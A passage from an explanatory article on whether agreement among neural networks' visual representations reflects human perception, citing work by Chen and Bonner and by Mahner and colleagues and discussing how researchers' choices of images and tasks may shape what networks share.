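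Agreement among networks is also not evidence that they agree with people. Chen and Bonner point out that researchers could train any number of networks to count the red pixels in a picture, and those networks would all share a dimension that has little to do with human vision. Something similar happened unintentionally in the photograph games, where paired agents grew more alike while moving away from human categories.

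The networks in these comparisons are also an unusual sample, because researchers built most of them to recognize things that matter to people. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may not cover the full range of possible visual representations. They examined nine networks that had received extra training on human similarity judgments, and eight had become more universal. This supports a connection between what networks share and what people perceive. It is also what we would expect if human choices of pictures and tasks had already shaped the other networks.
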